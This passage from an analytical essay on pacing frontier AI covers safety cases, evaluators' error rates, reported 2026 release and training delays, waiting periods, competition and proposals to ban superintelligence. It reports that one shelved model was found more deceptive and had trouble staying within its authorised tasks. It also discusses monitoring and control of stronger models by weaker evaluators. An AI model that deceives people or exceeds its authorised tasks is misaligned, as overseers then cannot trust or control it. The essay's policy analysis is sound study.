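An inability case doesn't depend on an evaluator catching anything once the system is in use, but every upgrade puts it in doubt. When a model crosses a threshold, as Astra did, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will work, so the evaluator's error rate matters again. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build on other firms' models, which may change without notice. Nobody can then be sure that the model in use is the one in the safety case.

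Full safety cases are still rare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls complete safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity not found in aviation or nuclear power.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

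In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 came close to applying the release rule, but OpenAI acted because of the model's own behaviour, not a measured decline in an evaluator.

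Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November. News reports sometimes confused two of them:

- **Releases.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on this.
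- **Training.** Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces gives the main purposes as better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

The pause in releases follows the four-step argument almost exactly, because Anthropic held the generator back until its evaluators improved. But the pause has little effect on what happens inside the company, so Anthropic also limited staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

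Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The group considers this a slight underestimate. Most progress continues during the delay because research continues.

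These judgements are compatible. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. A delay intended for security work is also better measured by its effect on security than by the arrival date. If Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal by January, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous systems arrive no later.

Waiting periods seem to do more. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve the next one.

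| Waiting period | Estimate | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Because both sets of estimates come from one model, their agreement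 is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

Evaluation has to improve quickly to keep up with generators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the research organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

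### Lost usefulness

Capping models' capability reduces the work they can do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A cap at the level of Opus 5.5 would therefore lose about half of the projects Fable 5.2 completes successfully. A cap at the level of October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%, would lose nearly all of them.

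A cap can have much worse effects than lost freelance work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical progress, some people will die because a cap delayed it.

Supporters of a cap can reply that it only postpones these benefits. Larsen and Dean's proposal would make existing models more widely available in the meantime. In their example, the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company can also reserve its strongest model for the tasks that need it. These replies are strong if the delay is short, but weaker if evaluators make no progress and the cap lasts for years.

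### Rivals

If one developer caps its models' capability, others may not. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). By Raschka's figure, if a developer held back for three months, anyone could then download an equally capable model without that developer's safeguards.

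In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies similarly argue that each company and country has strong reasons not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the threshold is and what would count as passing.

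Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that restraint in one country would also slow its rivals. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them with less to copy. This is a good reason to expect the American lead to shrink more slowly than a simple calculation suggests, but it would still shrink, and how much of China's progress depends on copying is uncertain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

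### Dangerous narrow systems

A cap on general capability doesn't apply to a system that is dangerous in only one field. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described a program that designed drug molecules. Normally an evaluator predicted how toxic each molecule would be and steered the program away from the most toxic ones. When the researchers made it steer towards toxicity instead, the program produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The program couldn't hold a conversation, and its training would have fallen far below any threshold in current law.

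This shows that a general cap isn't sufficient, but it may still be useful. Dangers of this kind are specific enough to address with filtered data, restricted access and narrow evaluators. Using a narrow program's results may also require many other skills, which a general system could supply. A cap would limit that help, but it wouldn't limit the narrow program itself.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic has already started paying for them.

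Amodei has proposed some limits on this advantage. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A rule can also exempt small developers, for example with a compute threshold. Anthropic's own delays suggest that its concern is sincere, but they may have cost it less than they appear to. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though shares move for many reasons.

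Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries about a different kind of capture. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve the model. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval, and auditors could favour one company over another.

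Westover also argues that a rule tied to evaluation would take effect too late. A driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff may find the brakes weaker than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. A company close to building a dangerous model also has research that others could steal, even if it releases nothing. And if a bad test result can stop development, companies have a reason to run fewer tests.

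This is a serious objection to the fourth step of the argument. The rule requires a stop when there is no good evidence that evaluation is keeping up, but the people applying it may accept poor evidence instead. Westover would therefore begin with limits that need no judgement about a particular model, such as a six-month wait before using any new model for AI research. Such limits are cruder and would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but they are much harder to get around by persuading an auditor.

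### Prohibition, pacing and resilience

Some people think no schedule of tests would be enough for superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, as did Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States.

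Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that a first failure might be irreversible, so developers couldn't correct an evaluator after learning what it had missed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares current development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 wouldn't be enough when nobody can see the edge, and he likens Amodei's November offer to slowing to 85. Opponents reply that a ban would be difficult to enforce because nobody can say precisely where superintelligence begins, and that work might continue in secret.

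Lifland and Westover share much of this concern but want to act before superintelligence is close. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to slow frontier AI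 development. CyberScoop reports that he is open to limits on research compute but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making safer models.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sympathetic to pacing than to a pause, after which development might resume in worse conditions. But Leicht thinks nobody has yet defined pacing well enough to put it into law.

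In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions, and they think the most neglected defence is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse.

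If they are right, delaying a stronger model by a few months sacrifices less than the Remote Labor Index suggests, because most organisations couldn't have used it immediately. The delay also reduces the danger less, because that depends more on how people use AI than on how capable it is. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A single cap on general capability would then fit the problem badly, because it would hold back work such as formal proof, where a weak evaluator can already check a strong generator, in order to limit work where generators are improving more slowly. Supporters of a cap can answer that finding and exploiting software flaws also has checkable answers, and that it is where OpenAI first judged a model to have reached a critical level.
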